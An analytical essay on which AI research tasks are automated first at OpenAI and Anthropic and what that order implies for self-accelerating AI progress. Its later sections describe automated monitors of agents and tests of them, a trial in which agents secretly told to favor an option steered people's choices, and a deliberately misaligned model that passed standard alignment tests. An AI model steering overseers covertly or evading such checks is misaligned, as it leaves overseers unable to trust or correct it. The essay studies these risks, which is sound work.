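OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, which favors tasks that have evaluators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents attempt 100 debugging jobs and 100 research plans. The classifier can establish the outcome of 90 debugging jobs, of which 45 succeeded, and 10 plans, of which 6 succeeded. The combined success rate is 51%, and 90 of the 100 tasks counted are debugging jobs. If the agents became half as good at planning, the rate would fall only to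 48%. The rate excludes the other 90 plans, the kind of task on which the forecast expects the slowest progress.

### Success rates by kind of work

OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), appeared in November and broke success rates down by kind of work. Eight of the rates appear in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

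The table puts them beside the best check available for each kind of work. The middle column is an informal judgment. Neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI classified the work this way, and a reader could reasonably move several entries up or down. The last four rows are decisions that, by OpenAI's account, people still make.

| Kind of work | Best check available | Agents' estimated success without help |
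|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Partial: someone can see later whether the run stayed healthy | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Partial: the person asking can try some of the answers | 72% |
| Communicating findings and status | Weak: a reader's opinion | 69% |
| Analyzing experiments and models | Partial: a program can check the arithmetic but not the interpretation | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Strong: software tests | 43% |
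| Launching training runs | Strong: the run starts with the right settings or it doesn't | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | Weak: a program can check that an environment runs, but not that it measures the right thing | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | Strong: same output, measured speed and cost | 25% |
| Setting research priorities | None | People decide |
| Choosing which ideas and results to pursue | Proxy: small experiments | People decide |
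| Committing large amounts of compute | Proxy: results at a smaller scale | People decide |
| Deploying a model | Proxy: capability and safety tests | People decide |

The decisions at the bottom fit the forecast, but the eight rates above them are in nearly the reverse of the predicted order. Agents averaged 34% on the three kinds of work with strong checks, 70% on the three with partial checks and 49% on the two with weak checks. The pattern holds even if monitoring is counted as having a strong check, which raises the strong-check average to about 46% and lowers the partial-check average to 65%.

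The reversal is weaker evidence against the forecast than it first appears. A strict check exposes failures that a loose one misses. If serving code returns a wrong number, a test fails and the session counts against the agent, but if a status update leaves out an awkward result, the reader may never find out. Part of the 44-point difference between communication and serving code could therefore come from grading. Inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users, is also harder work because it has to fit into a large system that specialists have already tuned. According to iXBT, OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents as the models improved.

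People with an exact evaluator also don't have to rely on a single unaided attempt. An agent that succeeds at a serving task 25% of the time will usually succeed at least once in eight independent attempts, and an automatic test can pick out the one that works. A person still has to choose among eight drafts of a research summary. Attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way, so the real gain from repeated attempts is smaller, but agents with a low success rate per attempt can still automate a lot of useful work. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve its serving software and cut serving costs by 20%. Agents later had the lowest of the eight success rates in this kind of work. It is unclear from the word "helped" how much people contributed.

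Developers build environments to make tasks checkable. As long as agents usually fail at building them, as the 29% result indicates, human work limits how quickly new tasks become available for verifiable-reward training.

### Where the ideas came from

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had supplied the core ideas behind two models, and Infobae reports the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, credited people with every idea they named as central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training, which shapes the model after pretraining, and in safety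 monitoring credited people with every idea for both models.

AI's first reported contribution to core ideas came in pretraining, the area with the steadiest numerical score. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that OpenAI has measured pretraining progress for years by the loss on held-out text. The loss on its current test set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. A researcher can test a suggestion from Codex by training a small model and checking whether the loss improves.

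This supports the forecast only slightly. The answers are recollections from a small number of people, and pretraining researchers may give Codex more credit than others do. Post-training also has automatic scores for mathematics and code, so the forecast implies that AI would contribute ideas there too. AI's contribution may also have been modest. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its loss during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

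OpenAI's staff still rate themselves above AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher agreed that people are better at choosing directions but doubted that this advantage would last long.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published figures on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's research and development is at each automation level. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4, where the AI leads and a human supervises, for 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. So more than 64% was at AL3, where AI does large pieces of the work while people make the decisions.

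Claude did much of the rating behind the 26% estimate, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. Slack messages are also biased, because people often write about the parts of a project that are going well or badly and rarely about routine supervision. If the raters missed some of that supervision, the 26% is too high.

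The share could also rise without any task changing level. In an invented example, a company does 100 jobs in February and AI leads one of them. By August, agents are so easy to start that AI also leads 34 small jobs nobody would have bothered with before, while the original 100 jobs are done in the same way. AI now leads 35 of 134 jobs, or 26%. The company would be working differently, but the higher share would not be evidence that AI had taken over any of its earlier work. Whether the share could rise this way depends on how Anthropic weights the jobs.

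The bigger problem for the forecast is that the published figures are totals. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an aggregate share can hide lines of research in which AI already leads every task. With ten research areas of ten tasks each, a total of 26% could mean that AI leads two or three tasks in every area, in which case the area doesn't matter much. It could also mean that AI leads every task in kernels and compilers and six tasks elsewhere, which is close to what the forecast predicts. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report a level for each kind of task, which would distinguish these cases.

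Outsiders have had one closer look, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and on interviews with staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, who says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The forecast would predict both findings. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish says that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would give competitors a roadmap.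 A breakdown by task would be the most useful evidence for the forecast, but it would also be part of that roadmap, so companies have a commercial reason to withhold it.

### Safety's share of the compute

Anthropic also reported that between 13 and 20 July, safety work used about 6% of all the compute for AI research and development, but about 12% of the compute for the part that AI drives.

If the two percentages count compute in the same way, safety work was more automated than other research by this measure. For example, if AI drove 30% of all research compute that week (an invented figure), the 12% of it that went to safety would be 3.6% of all research compute. Safety used 6% in total, so AI would have driven 60% of safety compute, compared with 28% of the rest. The ratio is a little over two to one whatever share AI drove. The percentages also imply that AI drove at most half of all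 research compute, since otherwise AI-driven safety compute would exceed total safety compute.

The result fits better with the view that safety work contains many small, scorable jobs than with a forecast that puts all alignment research last, which would have predicted the opposite. For example, Chen and colleagues had agents train ten known failures out of small models.

It is weak evidence about how good agents are at safety research, though. Capabilities research includes very large training runs that people approve, and if these count as human-driven, they would lower AI's share there even if agents were equally good at both kinds of work. The figures cover only one week and don't show which safety tasks the agents did or whether the results were any good. According to Raj, Anthropic says compute is an imperfect measure of its focus on safety, because safety research can take a lot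 of time and little computing. Nobody outside the company has checked the numbers. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's assessment was going to verify the compute spent on safety, but that this was dropped from its scope midway.

### Review, which AI took over without an exact score

At both companies, AI systems now do nearly all the work of judging whether agents are behaving acceptably, although this work has no exact evaluator. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August on its most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checks every action before the agent takes it, and another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People read about 50 of these. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity at either company.

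The companies appear to have automated the review of agent decisions because there were too many for people to read. AI arguably didn't replace human reviewers, since people never read a billion agent decisions a month. Monitoring for misconduct is also narrower than judging whether the research is sound, and the public figures are mostly about monitoring. Still, the case suggests that volume can lead a company to automate a task whether or not anyone can score the result.

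Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, has since tested the automatic part of the monitoring by planting failures in real agent logs and measuring how many the monitors missed. No company has published a similar test of the people who read what the monitors flag.

Large decisions show the opposite pattern, in which a company could hand over a task but chooses not to. People keep approval of a major training run or a deployment partly because mistakes are expensive and someone has to answer for them. These decisions would probably be among the last to be automated even if good evaluators existed for them. Human approval can also hide how much AI influences a decision. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favor. A company could truthfully report that people make all its large decisions while the agents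 that prepare the options largely determine the results.

### Other predictors of the order

Task length is the competing explanation with the most data. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, they completed 23% and 13%. Longer tasks are harder, but the 11-point gap in October is much smaller than the 54-point gap between monitoring runs and writing serving code. The kind of work therefore seems to matter more than length within this range, unless the serving tasks were also much longer than the monitoring tasks.

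Task length also predicts poorly across settings. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. Some of this gap comes from how researchers measure time, since a specialist may need only a tenth as long as the generally skilled programmer whom benchmarks assume. Dividing by ten still leaves a gap of three to four times. If evaluators matter, the mechanical scoring that benchmark tasks have and real tasks often lack would explain the rest. But real tasks also come with vague instructions and unreliable tools, so the effect of the evaluator can't be isolated from this comparison.

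Plentiful training data explains some of OpenAI's rates better than evaluator availability does. The internet is full of status reports and answers to technical questions, but few people outside a company have seen the software it uses to serve its models. Agents do well at writing reports and answering questions and badly at work on serving software, even though that work has the best check of the three. Troubleshooting is a partial exception, because OpenAI's staff say agents excel at fixing internal infrastructure, which is also private. An agent doing that work can make up for the lack of training data by reading the code and the error messages.

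The effect of novelty is hard to separate from the effects of training data and evaluators. A new kind of problem has few examples to learn from, and people usually build a test only after they have seen a problem several times. If AI is slow to contribute a new architecture, the reason could be novelty, a lack of training data or the lack of an evaluator.

Unlike the other factors, commercial value can cause evaluators to exist. Companies had a reason to build huge collections of programming tests because code sells. If value mattered only because it paid for tests, more valuable tasks would not automate sooner than less valuable ones with equally good tests. If they do automate sooner, value must also matter in other ways, such as by attracting better engineers or larger models.

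The AI researchers Epoch interviewed in 2024 expected software engineering to automate first. They were right about where use would begin, because code made up most of the agents' output at OpenAI in January 2026. But the agents were more reliable at monitoring and answering technical questions than at most categories of coding.

The tasks that AI does best are often short, familiar, valuable and easy to test, all at the same time. To separate the effect of easy testing from the effects of the other traits, researchers have to change the evaluator and keep everything else the same.

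OpenAI or Anthropic could run an experiment to measure how much an evaluator helps agents while they work. For a few hundred tasks of one kind, such as infrastructure changes, the company would randomly give half of the agents an automatic test along with the job description, and the other half only the description. Engineers who didn't know which agents had the test would grade the results. Task length, training data and value would be about the same in both groups, so a difference in results could be attributed to the test.

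Testing the effect of evaluators used in training takes a longer experiment. A developer would pair kinds of tasks that match in length, number of public examples and commercial value, and randomly choose one task in each pair to get a new training environment. It would then train the next model and see which task in each pair improved more. If the environments made no difference, the tasks that got them would improve more in at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. The developer would have to leave useful environments unbuilt during the experiment, which a company competing with others is unlikely to accept.

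Ordinary logs offer a less reliable alternative without delaying anything. Teams sometimes build an automatic check for reasons that have little to do with how good AI is at the task, such as a costly outage. Suppose agents complete 30% of tasks in each of two similar kinds of work. After a team adds a check for one kind, agents complete 55% of those tasks, while the rate for the other kind rises to 40% because the models have improved. The check accounts for roughly 15 of the 25 points. OpenAI already records success by kind of work and by month, so it would mainly need to add the date each check was introduced.

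## What the order implies for software-only acceleration

AI systems that do AI research can speed up their own improvement, because a better model can find better algorithms, which produce a still better model from the same chips. Software-only acceleration is faster progress from this loop without faster growth in chips. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware takes years to design and manufacture.

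The loop could eventually involve millions of AI researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers whom the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one benchmark, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, which Chan and colleagues say could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models.

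A large workforce doesn't guarantee acceleration, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe the strength of the loop with elasticities, which are the percentage change in an output when one of its inputs rises by 1%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% better algorithms make models 2% more capable, and that 1% more capable models find improvements 0.3% faster. Through this loop, 1% better algorithms lead to improvements being found 0.6% faster. Suppose better algorithms also directly speed up finding the next improvements by 0.2%, for a total of 0.8%. The algorithms are then 1% better but improve only 0.8% faster, so their percentage growth rate falls. Progress accelerates by itself only if the total is above 1%.

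The order in which research tasks automate affects how much a more capable model speeds up further improvements. For example, a model that writes excellent kernels but can't design architectures speeds up only one kind of improvement.

### Amdahl's law and the Gemini kernel

Speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the job depends on that part. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, puts this in numbers. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of time, and a share *f* of that time goes to a part that becomes *k* times faster. The rest still takes 1 − *f*, and the faster part takes *f*/*k*, so

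speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If the part becomes instant, *f*/*k* shrinks to zero and the speedup reaches its limit, 1/(1 − *f*).

The kernel that AlphaEvolve found for Gemini was 1.23 times as fast as the old one and cut total training time by 1%. If the old kernel took a fraction *f* of training time, the new one saved *f* − *f*/1.23, or 0.187*f*. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives *f* ≈ 0.053. Even a kernel that took no time would have made training only 1/(1 − 0.053), or about 1.06, times as fast. Google's 1% is a rounded figure. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the old kernel's share was between 2.7% and 8%, and the maximum speedup was between 1.03 and 1.09.

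Cunningham and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that uneven automation would cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training needs two processes that each use 1 unit of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, a 1.8x speedup. A second tenfold improvement cuts the total to 1.01, a further gain of only 9%. Progress then stalls until AI starts to improve the other process.

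Kernel speedups are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% of the hardware's limit can at most double in speed. By contrast, they report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They expect AI to help most where verification takes few resources, as in making finished models cheaper to run, and less with architectures. This expectation is theoretical, and they ask for data on which algorithms AI is actually improving.

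### The law applied to research

The same formula works for a whole research process. If a share *s* of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

| Share of the work that becomes instant (*s*) | Speed of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, and so does going from 90% to 95% automated. The forecast is that tasks without a good evaluator will be automated last, so the largest speedups depend on automating the tasks that are hardest to check.

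Pistillo and colleagues use this law to explain why companies will want to hand over reviews and decisions as well as coding. They quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, a session would finish five times as fast if people answered instantly. The gain for the company would be smaller, since an engineer can run several sessions at once and work on one while the others wait.

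Some slow steps don't involve people. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months, including a three-month training run. Even if all the other work became instant, generations would arrive only four times as fast. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this. A company could keep improving one model after its main training run, or use more efficient training to reach the same capability in less time. They say it is unclear how far either could go.

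### When other work can replace the slow tasks

Amdahl's law assumes that the company's mix of work stays the same, but the company could do more of the fast work and less of the slow work. For example, a team that used to choose one experiment carefully could run a hundred chosen less carefully.

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ. With equal weights on the two kinds of work, it is

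*F* = (½·*X*^ρ + ½·*Y*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- *F* is research output.
- *X* is the amount of fast, automated work.
- *Y* is the amount of slow work.
- σ measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. Below 1 they are complements, so a shortage of either holds back output. Above 1 they are substitutes.

Suppose the slow work stays at 1 while the automated work rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1), or 1.98. Output stays below 2 however much automated work the company adds. This is Amdahl's law with half the work accelerated. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)², or about 30, and it rises without limit as the company adds automated work.

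People can also move to the tasks that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes this shift in its model, which treats research as a large set of complementary tasks. If AI can do a share *s* of the tasks and has unlimited compute for them, research speeds up by at most (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is zero, this is Amdahl's 1/(1 − *s*). With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows a speedup of about 6 times instead of 2, and automating 90% allows about 370 times instead of 10. With limited compute, if the AI labor were worth only 100 times the human labor, the model gives about 68 times at 90%.

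These higher limits rest on the strong assumption that every person is equally good at every task. An engineer who used to write kernels would have to choose research directions as well as the people who already do it. Tadepalli rejects a similar assumption about AI. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same doubt applies to the engineers, so the true limit at 90% is probably well below 370.

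### Returns to research effort after full automation

If AI could do all the research, no human task would hold it back, and the main question would be whether extra research outruns diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) · *E*^λ

- *A* is the quality of the software, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves.
- *E* is research effort.
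- λ says how much more effort speeds up progress.
- β says how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

They assume that after full automation, software that is twice as good supplies twice the research effort, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), which rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady rate if *r* is exactly 1, and fades if *r* is below 1.

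Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of the central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. In their calculation, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

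The average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling research effort more than doubles the speed of progress. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ and β were both half as large, *r* would be the same, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the one before and the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. So even with a correct estimate of *r*, we would know little about how fast the acceleration would be.

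The estimates of *r* could also be wrong in either direction. Researchers measured progress during years when compute was growing quickly, so they may have credited better software with gains that needed more chips. They also left out most progress after pretraining, which would make the true *r* higher. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting published authors, which misses people in neighboring fields. Chan and colleagues add that *r* must eventually fall below 1, since software can't keep improving forever on fixed hardware.

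### Before full automation

The forecast implies a long period in which AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, models this situation, including hardware as well as software. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion if AI takes over research in both areas quickly enough. This theoretical result doesn't show that automation will be that fast.

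Tadepalli derives two conditions for software-only acceleration. AI has to become efficient fast enough, meaning that each chip supplies more research labor on tasks AI can already do, and capable fast enough, meaning that the share of tasks only people can do keeps shrinking. Each condition holds if its return is above 1. He estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%.

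If Tadepalli is right that efficiency is the tighter constraint, automating work on kernels, compilers and serving software first would ease that constraint early. This would help acceleration, but only until the easily scored improvements run out.

The capability estimate depends more directly on the order of automation. Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human-only share shrinks. If the remaining human tasks are hard because nobody can score them, rather than because they are long, his method overstates how quickly AI will take them over. The human-only share would have to shrink at less than about 29% of his estimated rate for capability to fall below 1. That margin is large, but it is difficult to judge whether it is enough without data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

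### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. If experiments and ideas are complements, a company with millions of AI researchers and a fixed supply of chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well researchers could replace compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per researcher, the two were probably good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes a software-only intelligence explosion possible.

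But the models were also growing, so researchers needed bigger experiments to study them. When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by the number of near-full-size experiments it could support, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, in which case even a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

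The data can't show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the researchers had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't change σ if the true ratio was constant, but it could change σ a lot if the true ratio shifted over the decade, especially in the version that counts experiments.

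Small experiments could loosen the limit if their results hold at full size. A company that can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models behave from small ones.

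The history of algorithms suggests that software-only acceleration will be difficult. Cunningham and colleagues summarize estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8 times and 98 times. If the difference comes from ideas that only help larger models, software progress would slow once companies stopped adding chips, even if AI produced ideas much faster. Agents that test ideas on small stand-in models would also be working at the scale where progress has been slower.

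Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for different algorithms and find them. We can't tell from the historical rates whether researchers had few ideas for improving small models or just weren't interested in doing so.

### How strong the loop is now

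Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI research doesn't yet accelerate by itself. In their words, the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be strengthening. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the product has to be above 1:

(return to research effort) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from better algorithms) > 1

They set the first number at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. The third is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The second therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% or so more productive.

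The estimate of the actual figure compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early coding agents had no clear effect on productivity, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have required productivity to rise about ninefold.

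The fourfold figure is a self-reported estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, so it may be too low for recent models if they add more per point than earlier ones did.

The result also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that the efficiency of model building, including the work after pretraining, grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold. If research effort still tripled each year, the first number in the formula would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so the 9% would be enough. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than algorithms are improving, the threshold is higher than 15%.

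Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They are most uncertain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. That effect depends on the order of automation, which a single company-wide productivity figure hides. A company whose kernel work is 50 times as fast and whose choice of projects is no faster could report the same average as one where everything is 4 times as fast, but the first company's next gains would be much harder to get.

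### Is the remaining work small or decisive?

Anthropic argues that research can speed up a lot even if Claude never gets good at choosing problems. Breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and between them, researchers scale something up, find what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic describes setting directions as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If so, Amdahl's law implies that research would go at least 11 times faster if everything else were instant.

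The NanoGPT speedrun gives this argument some support, since shallow and moderate changes produced most of its progress. But the speedrun used a small model, which could hide the value of ideas like the transformer. Setting directions may also take a small share of researchers' time yet determine most of the value of their work. Amdahl's law accounts only for time, so it doesn't reflect that AI could make a badly chosen project ten times as fast and still produce a useless result.

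Anthropic's own test suggests that people are still needed for these choices. Its models often proposed a better next step when a researcher had taken a detour. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. A model that improves on a researcher's mistakes could still make a project worse if it made every decision. Anthropic presents this second test as a check on whether its Claude judge favored other Claude models, and a judge that simply preferred their suggestions would have given a higher figure.

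Two problems Anthropic reports from its own work also fit the view that people limit the pace. Employees now have many more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing among them matters more. Human code review has also become a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. If review took a hypothetical 10% of engineers' time in 2024, reviewing 8 times as much code at the same speed would take 80%.

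Another critic, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, sees a different limit. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement, quotes him as saying that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way. Cunningham and colleagues also consider data a possible limit. They think better filtering of pretraining text is probably a one-time gain, but that AI could help build the training environments needed for later stages of training. OpenAI's low success rate on that task suggests that agents still have much to learn.

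Code review is easier to automate than choosing research directions, and Anthropic has begun to do it. Its automated reviewer reads every proposed code change before it merges. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had let all of those bugs through, so the reviewer can catch some bugs that people miss. The test doesn't show whether it could replace people, because Anthropic gives no figure for the bugs that people catch and the reviewer misses.

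### Capabilities that outrun checking

If the forecast is right, AI will speed up the work of making models more capable before it speeds up the work of judging whether they are safe. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at easily verified tasks such as mathematics, software and improving algorithms, but not at tasks that are harder to verify. The feedback loop of AI improving AI needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so it could continue while other abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across all abilities.

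*Some Simple Economics of AGI* explains why checking would fall behind. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but verifying the result still takes human time, so the work AI can do grows faster than the work people can check. In this model, the capacity to verify limits how much real value the economy gets from AI, however much the agents produce.

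A limit on how much work can be verified won't necessarily slow a company down, because it can use unchecked results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends 12 months developing each new model and 2 months checking that it is safe. Skipping the checks would shorten the cycle from 14 months to 12, a 17% gain in speed. Now suppose AI makes development ten times as fast and the checks take as long as before. The cycle falls to 3.2 months, and skipping the checks would cut it to 1.2, which is 2.7 times as fast. Faster development therefore strengthens the incentive to skip the checks. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand such steps to AI as well.

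The pressure is weaker if AI speeds up the checks too. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI already drives a larger share of its safety compute than of its other research compute, and its experiments show that agents can reduce known misbehavior when a benchmark exists. Chan and colleagues think AI could also help society respond to new risks. In cybersecurity, for example, attack and defense are both mostly digital, so AI could speed up both. AI could help design a vaccine quickly against a dangerous virus, but people would still have to manufacture it and give it to each patient.

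The weak point is the final judgment that the evidence is good enough. A company could ask another AI system to make that judgment, but that system may share the blind spots of the one it checks. Pistillo and colleagues report a case in which standard alignment tests failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A company that relied on those tests could put a misaligned model to work on its successor. Pistillo and colleagues, like Anthropic, worry that the misalignment could then compound from one generation to the next.

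Hiring more human checkers may also be hard. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people learn to judge work by first doing routine versions of it, so companies that automate entry-level jobs also remove the training that produces experts. In AI research, the routine work includes debugging experiments and tuning recipes, which agents are already taking over. A company could keep some of that work for junior researchers, but it would be paying them to do work that agents do faster, and it wouldn't see a benefit for years.
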